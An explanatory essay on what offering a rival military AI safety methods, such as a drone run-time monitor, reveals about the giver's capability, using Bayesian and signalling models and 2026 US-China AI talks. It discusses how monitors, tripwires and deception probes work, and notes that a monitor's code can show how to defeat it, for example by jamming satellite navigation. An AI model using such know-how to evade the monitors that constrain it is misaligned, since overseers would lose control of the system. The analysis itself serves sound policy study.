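# Offering AI safety methods to a rival: what the offer reveals about the giver's capability

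## What is being offered, and why might it give something away?

States that compete in military AI have some interest in the safety of each other's systems, because a weapon that malfunctions near a border or in a crowded strait endangers both sides. A state that is good at keeping its AI systems under control might therefore offer a rival some of its techniques. But a rival that studies a technique, or merely hears that it exists, may work out how advanced the other side's military AI has become and may change its own plans.

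Suppose a state has built an armed drone that searches a stretch of sea by itself and attacks the radars it finds. The state has also built a run-time monitor, a small separate program that runs alongside the drone's main software during flight. Several times a second, the monitor compares the drone's position and chosen target with limits that a commander set before take-off. If the drone is about to cross a limit, the monitor blocks the weapon and hands control to a much simpler program that only flies the aircraft home. A rival patrols the same waters with drones that seem to lack such a monitor. Should the first state (the giver) give the monitor to its rival (the recipient)?

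### Why help a rival at all

Much of the case for helping appears in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the March 2021 final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body. The commissioners expected AI to speed up warfare and leave less time to calm a crisis. Unintended escalation could start when a system failed, when two sides' systems interacted in untested ways, or when a person or machine misread a signal.

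In the drone case, the recipient's aircraft might mistake a coastguard ship's navigation radar for an air-defence radar and fire. The giver would see an attack and could not inspect the drone to learn that its software had misidentified the ship. If the giver's defences respond automatically, they may fire back before diplomats can make contact.

In a war, a rival is weaker if its drones crash or chase decoys, so no defence ministry will want to fix those faults. The giver wants the recipient's drones to stay inside their limits without getting any better at finding and hitting targets. This is a narrower aim than "safer weapons for everyone", and it isn't obvious that it can be achieved.

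The monitor is an example of an assurance method, which is a technique for making an AI system safe or for showing that it is. The term covers quite different things:

- Testing puts a weapon through many situations before anyone relies on it. A US Department of Defense directive of 2012 required fresh testing whenever an autonomous weapon's operating state changed.
- Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program cannot do certain things, such as release a weapon outside a set area.
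- "Automated escalation tripwires", which the NSCAI commissioners suggested that the United States, Russia and China could agree to build in, would stop a system from escalating a conflict in specified scenarios unless a human stepped in.
- Locks keep unauthorised people from using a weapon or from reprogramming it.

The commissioners also wanted research on weapons that keep authenticated records of what they did, so that foreign inspectors could spot-check them. These records would not restrain the weapons.

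### What safety costs, and what each side knows

Safety measures usually reduce performance. A drone that waits for an operator to confirm its target fires later than one that doesn't, and a rival may field its own model during a year spent on testing. The safety-performance trade-off is how much speed or performance a competitor gives up for each unit of safety. The NSCAI commissioners thought that success in battle might increasingly depend on how well AI performs. They feared that this would push states to field untested systems and to prefer designs that react too quickly for a human to oversee.

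A good assurance method reduces the trade-off between safety and speed. With the monitor on board, the drone may no longer need an operator's confirmation at every step, so its owner gets the same safety with a smaller loss of speed. The giver cannot control whether the owner uses that gain to make the drone safer or to make it faster and more aggressive.

How much performance a competitor will sacrifice also depends on where it thinks it stands relative to its rival. A competitor's capability is how far it could get in the race if it spent nothing on safety. The leader has the higher capability and the laggard the lower. The giver is usually the leader, though a laggard may also have a safety method worth giving. Information is private if each competitor knows its own capability but has to guess its rival's, and public if each knows both. Real rivals fall somewhere in between, because they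 learn about each other through spying and press reports.

Military AI is probably nearer the private end than most weapons are. A satellite can count missile silos, but a drone that a pilot flies by remote control may look exactly like one that picks its own targets. The NSCAI commissioners saw no feasible way for one state to show another that a particular weapon has or lacks a certain capability. The state would have to give foreign inspectors access to the weapon's code at short notice, and the commissioners doubted that any state would agree. They knew little about Russian and Chinese practice for much the same reason. They concluded that both countries probably lacked safeguards equivalent to the American ones, partly because neither had published a policy like the American directive. They could also point to the poor performance of Russian ground robots in Syria, which is better evidence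 because a state can test its weapons thoroughly without publishing anything about it.

### Transfer, exposure and signal

In the drone case, sharing safety methods with a rival can go wrong for the giver in at least three separate ways. People who worry about such sharing often speak of a single risk to national security.

One is transfer, in which the recipient's weapons improve. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that some safety techniques also raise a system's performance, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. They add that a safety advance can make a system more suitable for deployment. The monitor could easily do that. If the recipient's admirals have kept their drones in port because they don't trust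 them, they would send them to sea once they had a reliable monitor.

Exposure means that the offer reveals the giver's weak points. Suppose the monitor sends the drone home whenever its position becomes uncertain. A recipient that reads the code learns that it can send drones home by jamming satellite navigation, and it can do this to the giver's own drones for as long as they carry the same monitor.

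A signal is any action or message from which a rival can infer something it did not know, whether or not the sender intended it. If the giver offers a monitor for drones that choose targets over open water, the recipient's analysts may reason that nobody would build one unless such drones exist or soon will. They would then have learned something about how advanced the giver is, possibly from the offer alone, before they read any technical details.

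The transfer and the signal can occur separately. If the monitor reached the recipient anonymously, the transfer would be just as large, but the recipient could not tie the information to any particular rival. If the recipient's drones ran on such different software that the monitor was useless to them, there would be no transfer, but the signal would be unchanged. Exposure and signal are harder to separate, since both consist of information about the giver. Knowing a weak point helps the recipient defeat the giver's drones in battle, while knowing the giver's capability helps it decide how hard to race and how much testing to skip, perhaps years before any battle.

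Bucknall and colleagues treat advancing a rival's capabilities and exposing sensitive information as distinct risks, and they also consider sabotage, such as hidden backdoors in jointly built infrastructure. Under their scheme, a state's position in the race would presumably count as sensitive information, along with its design secrets. Treating position separately is useful in practice because the offer shows that the giver had such code, even if the giver deletes the revealing lines about satellite navigation before handing it over.

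Officials already connect safety talks with the question of who is ahead. In May 2026, while American and Chinese delegations were discussing AI guardrails in Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a television interview about the talks. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports him saying that Beijing was interested in the subject because America was ahead. Semafor quoted him as calling America "the undisputed leader in the world" on AI. An American minister has every reason to talk like this, so the remark is poor evidence of what Beijing wants, but it is a fair example of a safety conversation that was also a public claim about the gap, the difference in capability between leader and laggard.

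The signal is the subject from here on. Transfer and exposure come back only where one could mistake them for it.

### The "Permissive Action Link for AI"

The idea of sharing AI safety methods with rivals draws on the history of nuclear weapons. A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that stops anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States shared the idea with the Soviet Union during the Cold War, as part of a wider history of nuclear safety cooperation. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines that history in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), which covers both safety and security technologies. Jason Matheny called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". He was an NSCAI commissioner and the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), according to CSET's *AI War Games and the Challenge of China*.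 The phrase is attractive because a PAL makes a weapon easier to control without making it more destructive, so giving one away seems to carry little risk.

In its 2021 report, the commission recommended that the Departments of Defense and Energy fund research on locks against unauthorised use and reprogramming. It added that, "if appropriate", the United States could share the results with Russia and China to prevent the spread of certain autonomous weapons or a loss of control over them.

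Their main reservation is in an endnote. They did not know whether AI has any equivalent of a PAL, meaning a technology that makes accidental or unauthorised escalation less likely without also making the system much better at fighting. If one emerged, they wrote, the government would have to consider cooperation case by case. Their worry about transferring capability is reasonable, because a lock on a warhead adds nothing to the explosion, but software that checks whether a drone has identified its target correctly is hard to separate from software that helps it identify targets. The endnote does not discuss what Moscow or Beijing might learn about American progress from an offer.

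Little has come of the recommendation in public. Even the NSCAI web summary of the chapter keeps the advice to build such features but omits the sentence about sharing them, though perhaps only to save space. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security*, published in January 2025 by the American research organisation RAND, returned to the PAL comparison but reached a more cautious conclusion. It agreed that the United States might again want to keep its competitors safer for its own sake. But because help with safety could also advance Chinese AI, it considered it a "safer bet" to avoid technical matters and discuss risk management protocols or incident reporting.

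The two governments have ended up roughly where RAND advised, whether or not they were following its advice. Some of the commission's other recommendations have done better than the one on sharing. The commissioners asked for a US dialogue with China on military AI and for a Chinese commitment to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch decisions. Bucknall and colleagues record an intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and an agreement on human control of nuclear weapons that November.

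Formal talks then lapsed until 2026. After Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing that May, Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for an intergovernmental dialogue. Neither president had signed anything, according to the headline of The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. In September the American side proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that bear on national security, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that within days both governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and that a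 further AI dialogue was planned for November.

In the latest step, Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Eight days later, neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

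Neither government offered the other a safety method in any of these announcements. Distrust is the obvious explanation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests another, that two presidents can endorse cooperation and still get only a channel if no agency can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next step. China may be open to more. Before the May summit, its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, urged both countries to "check brakes before setting off", and the newsletter aisafetychina took this as a hint that Beijing would discuss a wider range of safety issues than the Americans had named.

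If a government offered its rival something like the drone monitor, the offer would have two opposing effects on the disaster risk, the probability that the race ends in an accident that harms all competitors. First, the recipient could keep its drones within limits while losing less speed, so it would have less reason to do without the limits. That ought to lower the disaster risk. Second, the rivals would know more about each other, because the recipient can infer something about the giver from the offer, and the giver can infer something about the recipient from the reply. Better knowledge of who is ahead can raise the disaster risk, at least in some models of technology races, because competitors who know where they stand may take more chances.

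## What does a rival learn from the offer itself?

Suppose the giver has announced that it will share the drone monitor but has not yet handed over any code. The offer is the only new fact the recipient's analysts have. How much it should change their view of the giver depends on what kind of state would make such an offer, and how readily.

Suppose that before the offer, the rival's analysts think there is a 30% chance that the giver is far ahead of them and a 70% chance that the two sides are level. They also think there is a 50% chance that a far-ahead state would make the offer and a 10% chance that a level state would. They can update their estimate with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching chance of an offer gives 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for a far-ahead giver and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for a level one.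 The total probability of an offer was 0.22, so the chance that the giver is far ahead is now 0.15/0.22, or about 68%. If both kinds of state were equally likely to make the offer, the estimate would stay at 30%.

Only the ratio between the two chances matters, and here it is five to one. The giver can't set that ratio, because it depends on what the analysts believe. An analyst who believes that states mostly push safety when they are not winning might put the chance of an offer at 0.1 if the giver is far ahead and 0.4 if the two sides are level. The same offer would then lower the estimated chance that the giver is far ahead from 30% to about 10%.

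The circumstances of the offer change the ratio too. Any government wants something to announce in the week before a summit, so the recipient should read little into an offer made then. An unprompted offer is harder to dismiss. If the giver offers the monitor to twenty countries, it may simply want to set a standard, but if it approaches only the rival that patrols the same waters, that rival may suspect the giver is about to deploy drones there. A giver that will discuss monitors for aircraft but not for submarines may be hiding an autonomous submarine, or it may have no submarine work to discuss. The recipient can consider all this before seeing any technical details, which can reveal much more.

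### Five ways to read an offer

Describing the giver as "far ahead" or "level" is a simplification, because the recipient is choosing among several explanations for the offer. Each would need different evidence to be believable.

- The giver already flies drones that need the monitor. It could back this up with something that only an operator of such drones would have, such as records from thousands of hours of monitored flight.
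- The giver is so far ahead that it can spare the monitor. *Conceal or Reveal?*, an article in the journal International Security about secret military capabilities in peacetime, argues that states are more likely to reveal a capability that can be duplicated, presumably because they lose less once the secret is out. A recipient might therefore suspect that the giver has something better in reserve. The suspicion is stronger if the gift plainly costs the giver something that a level competitor could not spare.
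- The giver is behind and wants the leader to slow down. This is easy to believe if the offer comes with a demand that both sides test for another year before fielding anything new, since a pause helps whoever needs to catch up.
- The giver has had an accident. An offer that arrives suddenly, deals with one narrow fault and coincides with the grounding of the giver's own fleet would fit. The recipient would learn that the giver has drones advanced enough to go wrong, which is only weak evidence about the gap.
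- The giver is bluffing. It has a monitor, or a set of slides about one, and no drones that need it. The recipient can ask for a demonstration and see whether one ever takes place.

More than one of these can be true at once, since a state that is ahead has had more chances to crash its drones.

Bluffs about capability sometimes succeed. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, recount how the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev declared in October 1957 that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. In 1961 Washington discovered that the United States had built 40 and the Soviet Union four. The boast did not help Moscow, because the United States responded by building faster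 and had over 1,000 by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States might have held back if Khrushchev had proved his claims. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that the Air Force already believed the Soviet Union was ahead. A false offer of safety help would carry a similar risk, because it might frighten the rival into a race that the bluffer is in no position to win.

### When an offer is proof, and when it is noise

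Economists who study signals ask whether different kinds of sender behave differently in equilibrium, when nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. In a separating equilibrium, only states that are far ahead of their rival make the offer, so a recipient that sees one can be certain the giver is far ahead. In a pooling equilibrium, far-ahead and level states do the same thing, so the recipient learns nothing from it about the giver's lead.

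Which of these happens depends on how much the giver loses by making the offer. Suppose the giver wants to look strong. It gains 10 points if the recipient is certain that the giver is far ahead, and proportionally fewer if the recipient is less sure. A state that is far ahead loses 2 points by making the offer, because the monitor is old technology to it.

If a level state would lose 12 points by making the offer, perhaps because the monitor is most of the advantage it has, it makes no offer, so an offer proves that the giver is far ahead. If it would lose only 2.5 points, level and far-ahead states both make the offer. The recipient's estimate of the chance that the giver is far ahead then stays at 30%, which is worth 3 points to the giver, more than a level state loses. (This assumes that the recipient would take silence as a sign of a level state.) If a level state would lose 5 points,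 it bluffs about 43% of the time. This is just often enough to bring the recipient's estimate after an offer down to 50%, where a bluff gains the level state exactly the 5 points it loses.

A gift that is hard to give is no proof of strength if it is equally hard for everyone. Suppose the giver lends the recipient fifty engineers for a year to fit the monitor to the recipient's aircraft. A state far ahead of the recipient may have engineers to spare, while a state level with it would be taking them off its own drone work. A press release is equally easy for both states, so it doesn't help the recipient tell which kind it is dealing with.

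*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies the same reasoning, adapting older models of military signalling to AI. In its games, one state tries to convince another that it would not abuse a decisive strategic advantage from powerful AI. The games cover four kinds of costly signal, including sunk costs, which a state incurs at once regardless of what follows, and tying hands, where it is penalised later if it breaks its word. The engineers would be a sunk cost. A public promise to fit the monitor to every one of the giver's own drones would tie its hands. But these games are about proving good intentions, which a state can do without proving that it is ahead.

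All of this changes if the giver would rather not look strong, perhaps because it fears that a frightened rival will skip its own tests. A state that is far ahead then has a reason not to offer the monitor, even if sharing it would make both sides safer. States that are far ahead and states that are not may then both stay silent, in which case the rival can't tell them apart.

### What silence gives away

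In the opening example, the rival also learns from the absence of an offer. A far-ahead state makes no offer with probability 0.5 and a level state with probability 0.9, so silence lowers the rival's estimate that the other state is far ahead from 30% to about 19%.

The unravelling argument, well known in economics, goes much further and concludes that silence can reveal everything. Suppose that a state's capability is 1, 2, 3 or 4, that all four are equally likely, and that every state wants to look as capable as possible and can prove its level with no downside. If nobody proves anything, the rival assumes the average, 2.5. States at 3 and 4 would look more capable if they proved their levels, so they do. The rival now knows that a silent state is at 1 or 2 and assumes 1.5, so a state at 2 proves its level as well. Only a state at 1 has nothing to gain from proving its level, so the rival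 can infer that a silent state is at 1.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved that a salesman who may withhold facts about a product, but may not lie about them, does best to disclose everything. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and treats whatever the salesman holds back as bad news. Milgrom credits the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

The result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the buyer can check the salesman's facts and that disclosing them costs nothing. It also assumes that the buyer knows how many facts there are and can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom mentions the case in which the buyer cannot tell how much there is to disclose, but leaves it for others to analyze.

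With safety methods, a rival usually does not know whether the giver has a monitor at all. A state may be silent because it has nothing to share or because its lawyers forbade sharing, so a strong state that stays silent can pass for one with nothing. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) models this for company managers who may or may not have news. It also describes how a manager can be caught withholding it. If investors learn bad news from elsewhere and the manager then produces figures showing that things are less bad than feared, the manager must have had the figures all along. A state could make the same mistake by unveiling its monitor only after a newspaper has called its drones primitive.

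Silence is also a weak signal if offers are rare. Suppose a state that is far ahead makes an offer with probability 0.05 and a level state with probability 0.01. The ratio is still five to one, so an offer raises the estimate from 30% to 68%, but silence now lowers it only to 29%. Relations between Washington and Beijing look more like this case. Nobody in Beijing had much reason to expect the offer of a safety method in 2026, so the lack of one is almost no evidence about American drones.

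Unravelling can also fail when the sender does not know what its audience wants to hear. The economists Philip Bond and Yao Zeng explain this in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018). In their example, a firm sells securities with unusually steady or unusually erratic returns and does not know which kind its buyers prefer. If the firm dislikes risk, it stays silent, because disclosure could bring a very good price or a very bad one. Firms whose returns are neither unusually steady nor unusually erratic disclose. As supporting evidence, the post cites studies in which the top business schools were least likely to disclose their rankings. A giver is in a similar position if it cannot tell whether news of a large gap would make its rival give up or panic. On this model, states far ahead and states far behind would both keep quiet, and the rival could infer from silence only that the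 gap was large in one direction or the other.

### Stopping an exchange

Once two states share safety methods regularly, a halt is unusual and can suggest that the giver has made a breakthrough. Suppose engineers meet monthly, and the recipient thinks it 10% likely that the giver has just made a breakthrough. In a given month, a giver with no breakthrough has a 2% chance of ending the meetings, while one with a breakthrough to protect has a 30% chance. If the meetings stop, the recipient's estimate rises from 10% to about 63%.

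American physicists gave a signal of this kind before there was any formal exchange to break off. American, Soviet and German scientists published important results on nuclear fission in open journals, but Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the Americans started to conceal theirs around 1940, as a bomb began to look feasible. A foreign physicist who read the journals could notice that American papers on fission had stopped appearing.

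Stopping an exchange is weaker evidence of a breakthrough if there are other good reasons to stop. If the American and Chinese talks on AI safety collapsed during a quarrel over tariffs, the quarrel would be enough to explain it. If the talks carried on but one side suddenly refused to discuss drones, the other would have more reason to suspect a breakthrough. A state that starts an exchange may therefore be unable to leave later without revealing something about its capability.

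### The nearest formal models

The closest formal treatment of an offer that reveals progress is about patents. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models two firms racing to develop a product such as a vaccine. Each can use an old technology straight away or spend time looking for a faster one. A firm that finds the faster one can patent it and license it to its rival, or keep it secret. Patenting shows the rival that the firm has the faster technology, and the rival may change its plans in response.

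For example, suppose the old technology takes two years on average, while the new one takes a year to find and then six months to use. A firm starting from nothing should search for the new technology, since 18 months is less than 24. But if its rival has already found it, and breakthroughs arrive at random at these average rates, the firm wins about 17% of the time if it keeps searching and 20% if it switches to the old technology. It should then switch, but it can do so only if it knows about the discovery, so a rival that hides the discovery may keep it searching. Kim and Poggi find that firms conceal when the prize is large enough and when the law gives strong protection to those who independently made the same discovery.

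The giver also learns from the recipient's reply. In the model, a rival that has already made the discovery can appeal against the patent at no cost, so a rival that does not appeal reveals that it has not made the discovery. Similarly, a state's eagerness to accept a drone monitor suggests that it had none. Former American officials told the South China Morning Post in July 2026 that AI safety talks could give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

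Patent licensing differs from sharing safety methods because a patent holder collects a licence fee and can legally stop its rival from using the invention, and the patent model includes no accident that harms both firms. In both cases, though, a firm may lose from disclosure even if nobody copies anything, because its rival stops making a mistake that helped the firm.

States also have their own reasons for secrecy. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) models two states that begin with no secrets from each other, choose how much to arm, and then bargain in a crisis. Each has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about its strength, even though this uncertainty, which comes entirely from their own choices, creates a risk of war. If this is right, openness about capability goes against a state's ordinary interests, and a recipient should want to know why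 a giver is making an exception.

Recent models of AI races deal more with transparency than with offers. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can keep to a safe pace or race, and suggest that the results might also apply to the United States and China. In one version, a firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival deploys its system. A firm that cheats can build a lead during the delay, so when the danger is in a middle range, the two can keep to a safe pace only if the delay is short. Firms may therefore gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by admitting an outside evaluator. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where firms watch for whether a rival has stopped, more transparency can backfire, because a firm that will quickly see its rival stop is tempted to wait for the rival to stop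 first. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that laboratories slow down if each publishes its capability findings at once.

None of these papers models a state that knows its own capability and decides whether to offer its rival a safety method, taking into account what the rival will infer from the offer. There seems to be no such model of an AI race yet, so the reasoning about offers has to draw on work on salesmen, managers and vaccine makers. The probabilities in the examples are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

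### How much did the rival know already?

A recipient learns little from an offer if it was already nearly certain about the giver's lead. With the same five-to-one ratio, a recipient that was 90% sure of the lead moves to 98%, while one that was 30% sure moves to 68%. The ratio is smaller if the recipient has other sources, because it already knows part of what it would have inferred from the offer.

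Rivals can already learn a lot about commercial AI. Anyone can test a publicly available model, and foreign laboratories do. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, notes that analysts can estimate the capacity of data centres from satellite images and open sources, but have far more trouble working out which algorithms run inside. The essay predicts that this will get harder as developers keep their best models internal for longer.

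Anthropic and OpenAI now have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources. Staff there are debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. Outsiders have seen some of what unreleased models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased models caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents. But seeing what a model can do in mathematics is a poor guide to what it could do in a weapon. The two laboratories have not opened their strongest models even to each other. They nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's models, but the plan covered only the public ones, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott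 and Hendrycks, 2026).

An offer is therefore likely to reveal most when it concerns systems that no outsider can test. A safety method for a public chatbot would barely change a rival's estimate of the gap, but a method for controlling an internal model, or a drone that looks from outside like any other, could change it a great deal. The main exception is espionage, since a few spies inside the leading project are enough, according to the LessWrong essay, to learn a decent amount about its capabilities and plans. A recipient with a good source in the giver's drone programme would learn almost nothing about capability from the offer, though the giver's willingness to help might surprise it.

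## What do the contents of a safety method reveal?

Once the giver hands over the drone monitor, the recipient's engineers can read its code. Suppose the code tracks up to forty aircraft and has a rule for what happens when one drone passes a target to another. The recipient's analysts may have been unsure whether the giver's drones chose their own targets, but now they have good reason to think that dozens of the drones will choose and pursue targets together. The giver included that code because the monitor doesn't work without it, not to impress a rival.

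A method usually reveals more if it fits only one system, and if only a state above a certain level of capability would need it. A lock that requires a code fits almost any weapon, and a state with crude drones wants one as much as a state with sophisticated ones, so offering it reveals little. The target-passing rule reveals more because it is useless to a state whose drones fly alone.

The Bayesian arithmetic for offers also applies to contents. Suppose the analysts think there is a 30% chance that the giver has drones that fight as a group. If it does, the chance that its monitor contains a target-passing rule is 60%. If it doesn't, the chance is still 2%, because research teams plan ahead. Finding the rule in the code raises the estimate from 30% to about 93%. A coded lock might be present 90% of the time if the giver has such drones and 80% of the time if it doesn't, so finding one would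 raise the estimate to only 33%.

Here is roughly what each of eight kinds of assurance method reveals about the giver's capability. Interpretability tools examine what happens inside an AI model while it produces an answer.

| Method | What an expert could infer about the giver | How directly |
|---|---|---|
| Test suites and pass marks | Where and against whom the weapon has to work, and how well | Directly for intended use, less so for performance |
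| Records of failures and incidents | What the weapon was able to attempt, and how much use it has had | Directly |
| Operating limits | What commanders trust the weapon to do | Partly, because lawyers set limits as well as engineers |
| Run-time monitors | Which decisions the main software makes, and how the vehicle moves | Directly from the code, barely from the general idea |
| Formal verification | The system's commands and structure | Directly from the specification, barely from the proof technique |
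| Evaluations for dangerous capabilities | What a model can and can't do | Directly from results, partly from the questions |
| Interpretability tools | The size and layout of the model | Directly, if the tool comes ready-made for one model |
| Locks against unauthorised use | That the giver worries about theft or misuse | Barely, unless the lock is part of the weapon's design |

### What a weapons test gives away

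The United States publishes a lot about how it tests autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's public *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), for example, recommends run-time monitoring, formal verification, automated searches for the conditions in which a system starts to misbehave, and follow-up tests of the ways it could fail. A Chinese engineer could use this advice but would learn only one thing about the United States from it, that the Pentagon considers these methods good practice.

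The test plan for an actual weapon, by contrast, contains at least the objectives and metrics of the tests, the criteria for entering and leaving each phase, the schedule, and the sources of funding, according to *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from the Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University. With such a plan for the sea drone, the recipient could work out roughly when the giver hopes to field it and how much funding it has.

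Even without the schedule, the test data would reveal something about the giver's plans. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI-enabled weapons, requires a set of test data that the weapon's developers never see. Testers build it from existing scenarios, such as the military's defence planning scenarios. The data have to represent real operations, and they include faulty inputs and conditions absent from training. If the images show one strait in winter, with its local ferries, the recipient can tell where the giver expects to fight. Removing the test results wouldn't hide much, because the choice of tests follows from the planned use. The department's guidebook *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) describes the development of such systems as closely coupled to the plans for using them.

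Pass marks are harder to interpret. Suppose the drone must identify a ship's type correctly 97% of the time from 20 kilometres away. If the giver has already fielded the drone and follows its own rules, the recipient may treat 97% as the drone's minimum accuracy at that distance. If the drone is still in development, 97% is only a target.

Gaps in the published rules can also be informative. The 2024 manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and leaves out reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. A foreign reader could infer that in December 2024 the Pentagon had no settled way to run operational tests on a weapon built around a large language model. The reader could not conclude that no such weapon existed, because militaries can build things they don't yet know how to test.

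Failure records probably reveal the most, because they show what a system can do as well as what it does wrong. A report that one drone passed a target to another, which then fired at a decoy, shows that the drones can pass targets to each other. A reader can also work out totals from rates. If the giver lists 12 such incidents and elsewhere gives a rate of three per 10,000 flight hours, the fleet has flown about 40,000 hours. Under the same manual, testers have to describe unexpected behaviour and failed tests as a system learns and changes. Their notes would show whether the weapon keeps learning after delivery, which is hard to find out by watching it from a ship.

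### Monitors, limits and proofs

A run-time monitor has to act before the drone crosses a limit, so its settings depend on how the drone moves. Suppose the monitor turns the drone back 1,000 metres before a boundary and is designed for a sideways acceleration of 20 metres per second squared, about twice the pull of gravity. An aircraft turning at speed *v* with sideways acceleration *a* follows a circle of radius *v*²/*a*, and it needs that much room if it is heading straight at the boundary. Setting *v*²/20 equal to 1,000 gives a speed of about 141 metres per second, or 510 kilometres an hour. The drone's top speed can't be higher than that if the monitor works, and it isn't much lower unless the engineers were very cautious.

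The list of decisions that the monitor checks is more valuable to a rival than the drone's speed, because radar can measure speed but can't show who or what made a decision. If the monitor checks only the drone's position, the main software may do little more than fly the drone. If the monitor also checks the choice of target and the decision to return fire, the main software presumably makes those decisions. A monitor is also weak evidence that the giver's engineers can't fully predict the main software's behavior. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook lists among the difficulties "black box" components whose performance in untested situations is unknown.

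Operating limits are more ambiguous. Suppose the giver's drones are forbidden to attack anything within five kilometres of a civilian ship. They may be unable to tell a frigate from a ferry at that range, or they may be able to and the giver's lawyers wanted a margin. A recipient that treats every limit as a sign of weakness will underestimate a cautious rival. Changes in a limit are better evidence, since if the five kilometres is later reduced to one and the law hasn't changed, the drones have probably improved.

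A formal verification consists of a proof technique, a mathematical model of the system, and a specification, which states exactly what the system must never do. For the drone, the specification might be that the software never issues the command "release weapon" unless the aircraft is inside a set area and the target belongs to one of eleven classes. The technique is the same for a drone and a lift, but the specification contains the drone's release command, the conditions on it and the number of target classes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, stress that a checked proof establishes something only about its own model and specification. They think that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing the right assumptions. If so, a recipient would most want help with the specification, which also reveals the most about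 the giver's weapon.

### Evaluations, interpretability tools and locks

An evaluation for dangerous capabilities tests whether a model could help with something like a cyberattack or a biological weapon, so its results directly show what the model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is a typical example. The company treats the model as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons but not new ones, and reports no sign that it can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities. A rival needs little inference to learn this from the results, although it may wonder how thoroughly the company tested the model.

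The questions in a safety test can reveal something about the giver's capability even without the results. If the giver shares a test of whether a model can plan the air defence of a whole region, its analysts must think the question is worth asking. They would not need the test for a model that lacked basic knowledge of the region's geography. But governments also commission tests for capabilities they merely fear, so a test's questions are weaker evidence of capability than its results.

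Interpretability tools can reveal the size of a model. A common one is the linear probe, a simple formula that uses the numbers inside one layer of a model to estimate, say, whether the model is being deceptive. The probe needs one weight for each number in the layer, so anyone who has it can count the weights to find the layer's width. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, the number of parameters is roughly 12 × layers × width². A probe with 10,000 weights, labelled as belonging to layer 80, fits in a file of a few dozen kilobytes and suggests a model of at least 96 billion parameters. Some designs depart from the formula, and size is only a rough guide to ability. The general method for training a probe contains none of these numbers, so it can be shared without revealing them.

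Locks such as the permissive action link reveal the least. A rival who learns that a drone needs a code before it arms learns nothing about how well it fights. The exception is a lock or safety device that is part of the weapon's design, as some nuclear ones are, because the giver can't explain it without explaining the weapon.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Two pieces of safety work from 2026 are useful tests of the rule because neither concerned a particular weapon and both showed what an American company's AI could do.

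Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes joint work with a partner, Theorem, in which Anthropic's AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers started with fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. They automatically converted these tests into specifications, and Claude then proved that no input up to a certain size could cause a crash. This kind of verification used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most projects.

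OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gave Russian programmers the details by the following morning. The proofs came to about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library.

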